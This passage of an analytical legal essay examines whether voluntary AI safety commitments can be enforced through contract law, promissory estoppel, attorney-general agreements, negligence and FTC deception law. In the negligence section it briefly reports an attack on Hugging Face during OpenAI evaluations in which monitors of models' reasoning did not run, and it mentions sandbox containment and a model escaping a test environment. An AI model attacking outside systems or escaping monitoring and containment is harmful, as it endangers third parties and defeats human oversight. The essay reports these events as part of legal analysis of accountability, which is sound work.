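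To prevent this, standards organisations ask patent owners to promise in advance to license their patents on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, or RAND. Motorola made this promise to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for its Wi-Fi patents, and to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for its video compression patents. Neither organisation had a formula for a reasonable royalty, and both left the terms to the companies.

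In October 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft licences for 2.25% of the price of each finished product. For a $200 console, that would be $4.50 for the Wi-Fi patents and another $4.50 for the video patents. Microsoft sued in November for breach of contract, although Motorola had made its promises to the standards organisations, not to Microsoft.

In the Microsoft litigation, Motorola conceded that its letters were contracts and that Microsoft could enforce them as a third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract whom the parties meant to benefit. The case is therefore weaker authority on that point than people often assume. Apple's case against Motorola is better authority because Motorola contested the point there and lost. Microsoft sent a copy of that ruling to the appeals court hearing its own case (Microsoft 2012).

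In that ruling, Judge Barbara Crabb found each element of a contract. The standards organisations offered membership on the terms in their policies, and Motorola accepted by joining. Motorola got to help shape the standards, and the organisations got an assurance that manufacturers could use them, so both sides received consideration. Motorola argued that the organisations had said they would not settle disputes over licence terms. Crabb answered that this did not release members from their duty to be reasonable. She also held that Apple could enforce the promises, since their main purpose was to protect companies that needed licences.

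Motorola then told the judge in the Microsoft case that it had promised only to negotiate in good faith, and that a court could not write a licence for the two companies. Robart (2012), in *Microsoft Corporation v. Motorola Inc, et al*, replied that Motorola had to grant a licence eventually, however long it negotiated. If no court could enforce this, he wrote, Motorola's obligations "would be illusory". Since neither standards organisation would settle the dispute, a court might be the only place to settle it.

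Robart still had to decide what "reasonable" meant in money. He held a trial in November 2012, heard eighteen witnesses, and wrote 207 pages of findings. He imagined the negotiation the two companies would have had if both had respected the promise. He then went through Motorola's fifteen video patents and eleven Wi-Fi patents, asking what each added to the standard, what alternatives had existed, and how much the technology mattered to Microsoft's products. According to the 2015 appeal opinion, which WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization) republishes, this was broadly the approach Motorola itself had proposed.

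Robart set the royalty at 0.555 cents per unit for the video patents and, according to Essential Patent Blog, 3.471 cents for the Wi-Fi patents. The appeal opinion gives the Wi-Fi figure as 3.71 cents. He also set ranges of reasonable rates, with upper limits of 16.389 cents for the video patents and 19.5 cents for the Wi-Fi patents. On the $200 console, Motorola had asked for more than twenty times the upper limit for either set of patents.

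A jury found that Motorola had broken its duty of good faith, both in its general conduct and by seeking court orders to block Microsoft's products. It awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, including $11.49 million for moving a distribution centre from Germany to the Netherlands to escape one of those orders. The rest was for legal costs. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2015.

### What the AI commitments lack

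"Reasonable and non-discriminatory" is no clearer than "robust internal controls", and arguably less clear than the ASL-3 threshold. These commitments differ in the arrangements surrounding their wording.

| | Motorola's patent promises | Anthropic's pause clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Standards organisations with written rules | The public |
| What the company got in exchange | A part in writing the standards | Nothing that it asked for |
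| Withdrawal | Irrevocable once the IEEE accepted the letter | Amendable by the board |
| Intended beneficiaries | Manufacturers that need a licence | Everyone |
| Evidence of what the words require | Expert valuations of patents | Anthropic's own tests and lists of safeguards |
| Loss from a breach | Legal fees and the cost of moving a warehouse | Mostly a higher risk of future harm |

What Motorola received in exchange for its promise, and its inability to withdraw that promise, matter most. If Motorola had only announced on its website that it intended to license fairly, and had kept the right to revise the announcement, Microsoft would have had a much harder case. The type of evidence matters less. A court would have no formula for assessing safeguards, but Judge Robart had none for setting a fair royalty either, and a court could hear from security engineers about safeguards just as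 he heard from economists about patents.

The courts enforced patent-licensing promises as contracts with particular organisations for the benefit of particular manufacturers. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, has argued that such a promise is really made to the public, which is also its beneficiary. Critics of AI companies might want to use that argument, but the courts did not have to accept it to enforce the promises.

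A beneficiary with a valid contract can still be left without a remedy. Essential Patent Blog's *Apple files opening appellate brief in second Motorola FRAND-related Federal Circuit appeal* (2013) reports that Judge Crabb dismissed Apple's contract claim on the eve of trial, partly because Apple would not commit to taking a licence if the rate exceeded $1 per phone. Apple argued on appeal that the promise bound only Motorola, which had made it.

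### Workers who could not enforce a code of conduct

The public's position looks more like that of the factory workers who sued Wal-Mart in *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 2009, on FindLaw). They worked for suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua. Wal-Mart's contracts with these suppliers included a code of conduct on pay, hours, forced labour and child labour. The workers alleged that suppliers often broke the code and that Wal-Mart knew it. They also alleged that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced and that Wal-Mart pressed inspectors to write favourable reports. The court assumed that all of this was true and still ruled against the workers.

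Unlike the pause clause, the code was part of a contract. The workers relied on its statement that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to monitor the standards. The court read this as reserving a right to inspect, because the paragraph was headed "Right of Inspection" and set out consequences for suppliers that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. Since Wal-Mart had not promised its suppliers that it would monitor them, the workers had no such promise to enforce.

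"Will undertake" can express a duty or a plan, and Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language* identifies it as the phrase at issue. A court might reasonably have decided that case differently. "We commit to pause" is stronger, but Anthropic's 2023 policy also set no penalty for a breach by Anthropic, and a court could infer from that that the company did not mean to give anyone a right against it.

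The workers also argued that the suppliers had promised decent conditions for the workers' benefit. The court answered that this could give them a claim only against the suppliers, who made the promise, and not against Wal-Mart, which received it. Anthropic's policy could lead to the same result. In 2023 the company promised that its contracts with distribution partners would bind them to the same or similar safety measures. If a partner broke such a term, Anthropic could sue the partner, and a member of the public harmed by the breach might try to as well. But the term would give neither the partner nor the public a contractual right to make Anthropic follow its own policy.

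### How a court reads unclear wording

If a commitment became a contract, the company's own interpretation of it would no longer get special weight. A court would start with the ordinary meaning of the words in the context of the whole document, and consider the parties' evident purpose. If more than one reading was still reasonable, the court could look at outside evidence, such as the parties' negotiations, their earlier dealings and industry customs. An intention the company never communicated would carry little weight unless the other side knew of it or had reason to.

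The parties have to make this case to the judge. In his February 2012 order, also in WIPO's collection, Robart refused to decide whether Motorola's opening offers had to be reasonable, because neither company had explained which law governed the policies, whether they were ambiguous, or whether he could consider outside evidence. He later ruled that Motorola had to make its opening offers in good faith but could ask for more than the final reasonable rate, a reading between the two sides' positions.

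When these methods fail to settle the meaning, a court can apply the rule against the drafter (*contra proferentem*). Under section 206 of the Restatement, a court choosing between reasonable readings generally prefers the one that is worse for the party who supplied the words, because that party could have been clearer and should not benefit from the ambiguity. California has a similar rule in its Civil Code. Courts apply the rule most readily to standard forms, especially insurance policies, where one party writes all the terms and the other cannot negotiate them.

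If OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex were a contract case, a judge who found both readings of the safeguard clause reasonable, and no other evidence favouring either, would probably choose the critics' reading. OpenAI's admission that the clause is ambiguous, which it used as a defence in the system card, would then help its critics.

The rule is less useful for vague terms. A court can use it to choose between two meanings of "in conjunction with", but not to decide when controls become "robust", because that term doesn't present two competing meanings. The rule also assumes that one side drafted the text. Sixteen companies and two governments were involved in the Seoul commitments. If White House officials supplied the wording of the 2026 Accord, the rule might favour the companies. Section 207 could then help the public, since it favours a reasonable meaning that serves the public interest.

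### Copying a promise into another contract

The simplest way to make a voluntary commitment binding is to put it in an ordinary contract. Suppose a hospital pays for two years of access to an AI model, and the developer agrees in the contract to maintain the safeguards in the current version of its safety framework throughout. The hospital's fees are consideration and the developer has made the promise to a named customer, so nobody needs to ask whether a web page was an offer. The contract can refer to the framework instead of reproducing it, as long as it clearly identifies the document and requires the developer to comply with it.

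The developer's obligations depend on how the contract refers to the framework. If the contract names a version and date of the framework, the developer must keep those safeguards for the hospital even after it amends the public policy. If the contract refers to the framework "as updated from time to time", the developer can still amend it, and the hospital is again protected only by the requirements of good faith and notice. A statement that the developer "has published a safety framework" doesn't commit it to following that framework. If the contract doesn't mention the framework, a clause limiting the agreement to the signed document will usually exclude it.

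The hospital could then terminate the contract or claim its losses if the developer dropped a safeguard, subject to any limits on liability the hospital had accepted. It would have no duty to use these rights for anyone else's benefit, and might prefer not to use them if it was happy with the model.

A government contract works in much the same way, although the customer is supposed to act for the public. An agency buying AI services could require the supplier to follow its safety framework and cancel the contract if it didn't. Members of the public generally couldn't enforce that term themselves. In 1928 New York's highest court rejected a claim by the owner of a warehouse that burned down after a water company under contract with the city of Rensselaer failed to supply enough pressure to the hydrants. The court held that the company had made its promise to the city and had not taken on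 liability to every resident whose building might catch fire. Section 313 of the Restatement keeps that presumption for public contracts, so a citizen cannot recover for the consequences of a breach unless the contract's terms or the government's own liability allow it.

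## Can people who relied on a promise, or were harmed when it was broken, enforce it?

People who relied on a promise, or were harmed when it was broken, usually can't enforce it, judging by the few comparable cases. Someone who changed plans because of a developer's promise may have a claim even without a contract, but must show that the promise was clear and that relying on it was reasonable. Someone injured by an AI system can sue for negligence and cite a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. The safety promises that a court could most easily enforce are the ones OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, but those officials had powers that employees, customers and donors lack.

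### Promissory estoppel

Courts normally don't enforce a promise under contract law if nobody gave anything in exchange for it. Judges made exceptions, now called promissory estoppel, when someone had acted on the promise and would suffer if it were broken. The legal scholar Samuel Williston coined the term in 1920, according to H2O's *Promissory estoppel*. Some lawyers at first expected the doctrine to cover only family and charitable gifts, but courts have applied it much more widely.

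The usual statement of the rule is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* reproduces. A claimant must prove four things:

- The defendant made a promise.
- The defendant should reasonably have expected it to make someone act, or refrain from acting.
- It did have that effect.
- "Injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise."

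The person who relied on the promise can be someone other than the person who received it. This helps anyone who acted on a pledge that a company made to a government. But a court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", which often means making the defendant repay what the claimant lost by relying on the promise, rather than perform it.

### General Motors and Willow Run

Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, persuaded a judge to hold General Motors to its public assurances, but lost on appeal six months later. The township had granted GM eleven tax reductions for two local plants. In 1988, GM applied for one that would halve the personal property tax for twelve years on a $75 million project to build the Chevrolet Caprice at its Willow Run plant. At the public hearing, plant manager Harvey Williams said that with "favorable market demand" the project would allow Willow Run to "continue production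 and maintain continuous employment for our employees". The township board approved the request unanimously.

In December 1991 General Motors announced that it would move Caprice production from Willow Run to Arlington, Texas. It had projected sales of 330,000 Caprices a year, but sales had fallen below 100,000. The township sued. The trial judge found no contract, but he held that Williams had made a promise and that the township had given up tax revenue because of it. In February 1993 he ordered General Motors to keep production at Willow Run for as long as it made the car.

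In *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993), the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order on two grounds. Promissory estoppel requires an "actual, clear, and definite promise", and the judges thought Williams had only expressed a hope, in the kind of exaggerated language companies use when they want a tax break. They also thought relying on his words would have been unreasonable anyway. Several speakers at the same hearing had complained that General Motors was promising nothing, and no member of the board had contradicted them. The board could have made its approval conditional on a commitment to stay, but it didn't.

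Lett (1995), in *Tax Abatements and Promissory Estoppel*, reports that the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear the case and that the plant closed. He argues that the trial judge was right and that the appeal court should have deferred to his finding that there was a promise. This is a fair criticism of the appeal court's first ground, since the trial judge had heard the witnesses. The second ground is harder to dispute, because a county official and several other speakers had pointed out the risk before the vote.

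An AI safety policy would probably do better than Williams's speech on the first ground, because "We commit to pause" is much closer to a promise than a remark about what a project will allow. It would do about as badly on the second, because developers warn readers that they may amend the text.

Unclear wording is also a bigger problem for an estoppel claim than for a contract claim. California courts, like Michigan's, require a clear promise before they apply promissory estoppel. OpenAI's admission that its safeguard clause was ambiguous would help its critics in a contract case, but a court hearing an estoppel claim might conclude that a clause with two reasonable readings promises neither.

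### Who might claim to have relied on a safety promise?

Employees have the best evidence of reliance. Suppose a researcher turned down a better-paid job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic should have expected a safety policy to attract people who care about safety. In 1981 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a similar claim by a pharmacist who had quit one job and declined another to accept an offer that the new employer then withdrew. The court based his damages on what he lost by giving up those jobs.

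But unlike the pharmacist, the researcher got the job she was promised. She also received her salary and knew when she joined that the board could rewrite the policy. A sympathetic court might award her the difference in pay for as long as she needed to find other work, but it would be very unlikely to order Anthropic to stop training a model because one employee had relied on the policy when she took the job.

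A customer might build a product around a model because of the developer's safety policy, then have to replace the model when the developer weakens the policy. The customer's loss is the cost of switching, which is easy to measure. The main obstacle to recovering it is the customer's written contract with the developer. Courts are reluctant to use promissory estoppel to add a promise to a relationship that a contract already governs, particularly if the customer agreed that the contract was complete. The customer would also need proof, such as a procurement memo, that the policy affected its choice of model.

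Rival developers that made matching pledges could argue that they spent money on safeguards, or delayed a model, because they expected the others to do the same. Anthropic has said that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, which is some evidence of influence. However, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A company with such a clause will struggle to show that it relied on its rivals' pledges. It can also limit its loss by loosening its own policy, so a court may see no injustice that requires enforcing the promise. At most, it might recover spending that it can trace to the other company's promise. Suing is also risky, because competitors that agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law.

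A government might say that it postponed regulation because the industry had promised to regulate itself. This resembles Ypsilanti's claim, except that the government gave up regulation rather than taxes. Reliance would be difficult to prove, since legislatures fail to act for many reasons, and the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments expected regulation to follow. A bigger obstacle is section 90's last element, which requires that enforcing the promise be the only way to avoid injustice, because a government that feels misled can still pass the law it put off. If a court did find for the government, the most useful remedy would be an order holding the company to its promise until the legislature had time to act, because nobody could reliably calculate damages for a postponed law.

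### Musk v. Altman

The main AI case about relying on a promise concerns the roughly $38 million that Elon Musk gave OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property there.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, pleading breach of contract and promissory estoppel, among other claims. He said OpenAI had agreed to remain a nonprofit, develop AGI for humanity's benefit and share its technology openly, in what he called the "Founding Agreement". No single signed document had that name, and Musk pieced the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. He withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal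 court in August.

The lack of a written contract troubled the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who said at a hearing that it was "just a lot of money" to give "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025 she made Musk choose between two overlapping claims. He dropped the one for an implied contract and kept a claim for unjust enrichment, under which a defendant must give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. The later trial therefore did not test whether the founders' statements had made a contract.

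Musk's central claim was now breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular public purpose and the recipient must use it for that purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Courthouse News reports that she found no contract or gift document setting out terms, only a series of emails. According to the report, she still rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called the emails "highly suggestive" and the existence of a trust "a toss-up".

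In September 2017, Musk emailed that he would stop funding OpenAI unless he got "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" A reader could take the reply as the promise Musk had demanded, or as a statement of how Altman felt that day.

Gonzalez Rogers returned to the question in January 2026, in an order sending *Musk v. Altman* to trial. She held that a donor can sue to enforce the terms of his own gift, even if he made it through an intermediary. She also rejected the argument that Musk's conditions could not create a trust because they matched what OpenAI already was. A donor can, for example, give money to a research hospital specifically for medical research. The parties disputed whether Musk had attached those conditions, so she left that question for trial.

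The order also allowed a fraud claim, which matters for safety promises because fraud doesn't require a contract. Under California law, anyone who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it, so a promise made without that intention can be a false statement of fact. In private notes from November 2017, which Musk's lawyers obtained, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a social purpose.) A developer that published a pause clause while secretly planning to drop it could face the same kind of claim. But few plaintiffs will find notes like Brockman's, and plaintiffs must still prove that they relied on the promise and lost something. Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk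 v Altman et al*.

After a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and OpenAI argued that the period began no later than 2019, when it created the for-profit. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

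Nobody decided whether OpenAI had made an enforceable promise or broken one. The jury stopped at the first question on its form, as the title of the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) indicates. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" because, in his view, Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. That may be a good reason to enforce the deadline for suing, but it doesn't answer the question about the trust.

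Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the time limit expired was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeal courts rarely overturn such a finding if substantial evidence supports it. Musk also had antitrust claims that could lead to a second trial (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

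The time limit for suing is a problem when a developer weakens a safety policy gradually. After the first small change, a claimant can show little loss, and the developer can call the change a clarification. By the time the developer has clearly abandoned the promise, a court may decide that the claimant should have sued over an earlier version.

### The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI

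OpenAI's nonprofit must use its assets for the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. State attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf, and they do not need to prove a donation, a private assurance or reliance on anyone's emails. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them in this case as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, and has ten years to sue over charitable assets, whereas Musk had three.

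The two officials also had leverage because they could have gone to court to oppose OpenAI's proposed restructuring, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for commitments from OpenAI. The table lists the ones that concern safety, taken from Delaware's announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

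| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors' priorities | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | Both |
| Power to stop a release | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it | Both |
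| Approval | A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right to approve safety and security actions | California |
| Committee chair | The chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives its safety information | Both |
| Other directors | Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors will not sit on the company's board | Both |
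| Users | OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce risks "to teens and others" | California |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff are available to meet the attorney general quarterly | California |
| Changes | The attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | California |

Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

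California's agreement with OpenAI has most of what the voluntary commitments lack, including two named parties that each gave something. OpenAI cannot amend it alone, since ending it requires both parties' written consent, and the San Francisco Superior Court will resolve disputes. The attorney general recorded that he was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations. Ypsilanti's board could have asked General Motors for a similar agreement before it voted.

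Most of the duties govern who makes decisions and what they may consider. OpenAI did not promise either state that it would follow its Preparedness Framework or keep any particular safeguard. If the committee considered only the mission but approved a dangerous model by mistake, OpenAI might still have kept every commitment in the table. Some of the wording is also as vague as anything in the voluntary pledges. Almost any effort would count as continuing to take "measures" to protect teenagers, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what it treats as a "safety and security" issue.

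The agreements may also have given some legal force to OpenAI's 2018 Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. In Delaware's summary, the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's version is weaker, because OpenAI agreed only to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use". A court could easily order OpenAI to put the Charter back on its website, but it would be much harder to persuade a court that a rival project was "value-aligned" and close enough to AGI that OpenAI had to help it.

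There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. This partly answers Weissman, a critic who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI had also not yet named the second separate director it had promised to name by late October. That promise has a date and a number, so the attorneys general could enforce it without arguing about its meaning.

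Only the two attorneys general can decide to enforce the agreements. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken them can complain to either office but has no clear right to sue. An attorney general can also sue OpenAI without relying on the agreement. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

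### Negligence

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence even if they never heard of the developer's promises. The claim requires that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. They can use the promise as evidence of what reasonable care required.

The Hugging Face attack shows how this could work. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring the models it used internally. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Someone suing over the attack could use the earlier statements to show that OpenAI knew of the danger and thought monitoring was practical. OpenAI could answer that its policy described good practice for other uses of its models, or that monitoring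 would not have stopped the attack.

Courts generally let a jury see a company's safety rules but don't treat every breach as negligence. In 1968 the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of a police department's driving rules in a case about a crash, partly because an organisation's own rules reflect an informed judgement about which precautions are feasible. In 2002 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled on a case about a customer who slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart. It held that the jury could consider the store's manual, but that the trial judge should not have told jurors the manual showed what the company regarded as ordinary care, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does.

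A voluntary promise can do more than supply evidence if the developer would otherwise owe no duty at all. American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. But under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who takes on services for someone else, paid or unpaid, may owe a duty to third people whose safety depends on them. If he performs the services carelessly and a third person suffers physical harm, he is liable in any of three situations:

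- His carelessness increased the risk.
- He had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the other party or the third person relied on him.

Suppose a developer agrees to monitor the AI agents that run a chemical plant, and the plant's owner dismisses its night inspectors as a result. If the developer lets the monitoring lapse and an explosion injures a neighbour, the neighbour has a good claim, because the owner relied on the monitoring. A general promise on a website to watch for misuse is a much weaker basis for a claim. It isn't clearly a service to anyone, and courts differ on whether a promise is enough before the company has begun to carry it out. If the company never started monitoring, the public may face the same risk as if it had promised nothing. The section is also limited to physical harm, so it would not cover most of the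 cost of a cyberattack.

The factory workers who sued Wal-Mart over its code of conduct also tried this theory. The court rejected it because Wal-Mart had not taken on a duty to monitor its suppliers or protect their workers.

Section 324A may fit outside auditors better than developers, since an auditor performs a service for another company. The auditor's liability would then depend heavily on the scope of its work. In 1998 the California Supreme Court rejected claims against Dow Chemical by women with silicone breast implants. Dow Chemical had done research on silicone for the company that made the implants, but the court held that this did not mean it had taken responsibility for the implants' safety. An auditor that a developer hires under the 2026 White House Accord could similarly argue that it had agreed to check internal controls but had not agreed to protect everyone the model might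 affect.

### Does liability punish companies for promising more?

A detailed safety policy gives a plaintiff's lawyer a list of things the developer may have failed to do, which the lawyer would not have against a developer with no policy. If courts treated each breach as negligence, companies would have a reason to promise less, or to replace "we will" with "we aim to". OpenAI may already have responded to legal risk this way. Not For Private Gain points out that the company wrote a narrower framework to comply with California's law, under which it can be penalised for breaking that framework. Under the narrower framework, OpenAI "may solicit" outside input, whereas its voluntary framework provides for outside evaluations and tests of its safeguards.

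Indiana's rule is a reasonable compromise, and the court defended it as a way to encourage companies to follow best practices without making them legal requirements. Promising more still puts a company at a disadvantage, because jurors hear that it broke its own rule and may not care much that the rule wasn't a legal requirement.

A company can't escape negligence law by making no promises, which weakens the objection. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried them, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A plaintiff suing an AI developer with no safety policy could show the jury what the developer's competitors had promised to do and ask why the developer had not done the same.

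## Is breaking a safety promise a deceptive business practice?

Breaking a safety promise can be a deceptive business practice. A government agency can bring a deception case even if there was no contract, no customer relied on the promise and no one lost money. A developer runs the greatest legal risk when it makes a specific promise about its own conduct, leaves the promise on its website and does something else. It runs much less risk if it openly withdraws the promise first. By early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether breaking an AI safety commitment was deceptive, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating several developers and California had sued OpenAI.

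### The federal test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress left "deceptive" undefined. In 1983 the FTC published its own reading, the Policy Statement on Deception, which courts have largely followed. The agency looks for three things:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead
- a consumer whom it would mislead while acting reasonably in the circumstances
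- materiality, meaning that the point is likely to affect people's choices about a product

The FTC considers the "net impression" a statement leaves as well as its literal wording. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model, then discloses on page 40 of a technical report that the experts sometimes get two days and never see the finished version. Each sentence may be true, but most readers would overestimate how much testing there is. The FTC also holds a company responsible if reasonable consumers could read its claim in two ways, one of them false.

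In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI admitted that its safeguard clause was ambiguous. That admission might defeat an estoppel claim, but in a deception case it would come close to conceding that the reading OpenAI failed to honour was a reasonable one. The FTC would still need to find consumers who had any view about a table of safeguards. But when a company addresses a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement, and the security staff who choose AI models for a bank may well read such tables.

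The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. A company can rebut that presumption. A developer might show, for instance, that hardly any customers had heard of its promise to protect model weights and that none had chosen a product because of it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive, that it succeeded or that anyone lost money. The problems with reliance that helped to defeat Ypsilanti Township and Northwest's passengers therefore matter much less here. The FTC acts for consumers in general and aims to stop misleading statements, ideally before they do much damage. But only the FTC can enforce section 5, so a customer who thinks a developer has broken its word can complain to the agency but cannot sue under the federal act. States have similar laws, some of which allow private suits.

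### The privacy-policy cases

The FTC began applying this test to voluntary policies in the late 1990s, when websites started posting privacy policies that in most cases no law required. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of promising not to share optional details such as members' income and marital status without permission, then disclosing them to marketers. GeoCities settled. The company had been free to say nothing about members' data, just as AI developers were free to publish no safety frameworks in 2023, but the FTC took the position that any policy a company does publish must be truthful.

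The FTC's 2014 case against Snapchat concerned claims about how a technical system worked. The company told users that the photos they sent would "disappear forever" after a few seconds. The FTC alleged that recipients could keep them by several simple methods, such as opening the messages in another company's app. By the same reasoning, a developer's claim that its sandbox can contain a model may be deceptive if it can't.

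Facebook's case is more relevant to changes of policy. In December 2009 the company changed its site so that some information users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. In 2011 the FTC charged that making this change without users' consent was deceptive and unfair. It had taken a similar position in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had rented out customers' data and then rewritten its privacy policy to allow this.

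AI developers often amend their safety policies, but the comparison with Facebook is imperfect. Facebook's users had already handed over their information under the old terms and could not take it back. A Claude or ChatGPT subscriber who dislikes a new safety policy can usually leave at the end of the month. A company that has paid for two years of access has a better complaint, similar to the one against the pest control company Orkin. Orkin had promised about 207,000 customers that their annual fees would stay fixed, then raised them. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was an unfair practice, even though Orkin had raised the fees openly.

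### The case for enforcing the 2023 commitments

Soon after the July 2023 White House event, the law firm Kelley Drye applied the same reasoning to AI in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”*. Senior officials of seven companies had publicly affirmed the commitments, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act on a promise made in a blog post or at a public forum as well as one in an advertisement. Kelley Drye conceded that many of the commitments were vague or concerned future actions but thought that at least two were already enforceable: the promises to test for a list of risks and to report publicly on what systems can and cannot do. The firm noted that the FTC considers the message an ordinary consumer receives, not how "a contracts lawyer" would read the wording.

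The best precedents involve voluntary codes. Under the US-EU Safe Harbor programme, American companies could promise to follow a set of privacy principles when they handled Europeans' data. Joining was optional, but the FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply. It has also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own principles. These cases are good authority that a company can't advertise that it follows a voluntary code and then ignore it.

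The FTC's privacy cases are weaker authority on what a vague code requires. In many of the Safe Harbor cases, a company's annual certification had simply lapsed, which the FTC could confirm by looking at a government list. It could not check in the same way whether a developer's programme for detecting insider threats is "robust". As Kelley Drye admits, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested the agency's approach less often than the number of cases suggests.

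The FTC can demand a company's red-teaming records and find out whether the company did the testing, whereas Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what the companies had published.

### Boasts, goals and changes of mind

The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a false advertising claim over YouTube's statements about free expression, including that everyone deserves to have a voice, because it considered them too lofty and vague. "We build AI responsibly" would very likely count as puffery too, but "We tested this model for biological risks before release" would not, because it is either true or false.

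A vague adjective doesn't turn a whole sentence into puffery. If a developer advertises "robust monitoring", a court may be unwilling to decide how good monitoring must be to count as robust, but it can determine whether the developer did any monitoring. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. A developer that says its test environment is secure therefore needs evidence at that time, even if no model has escaped.

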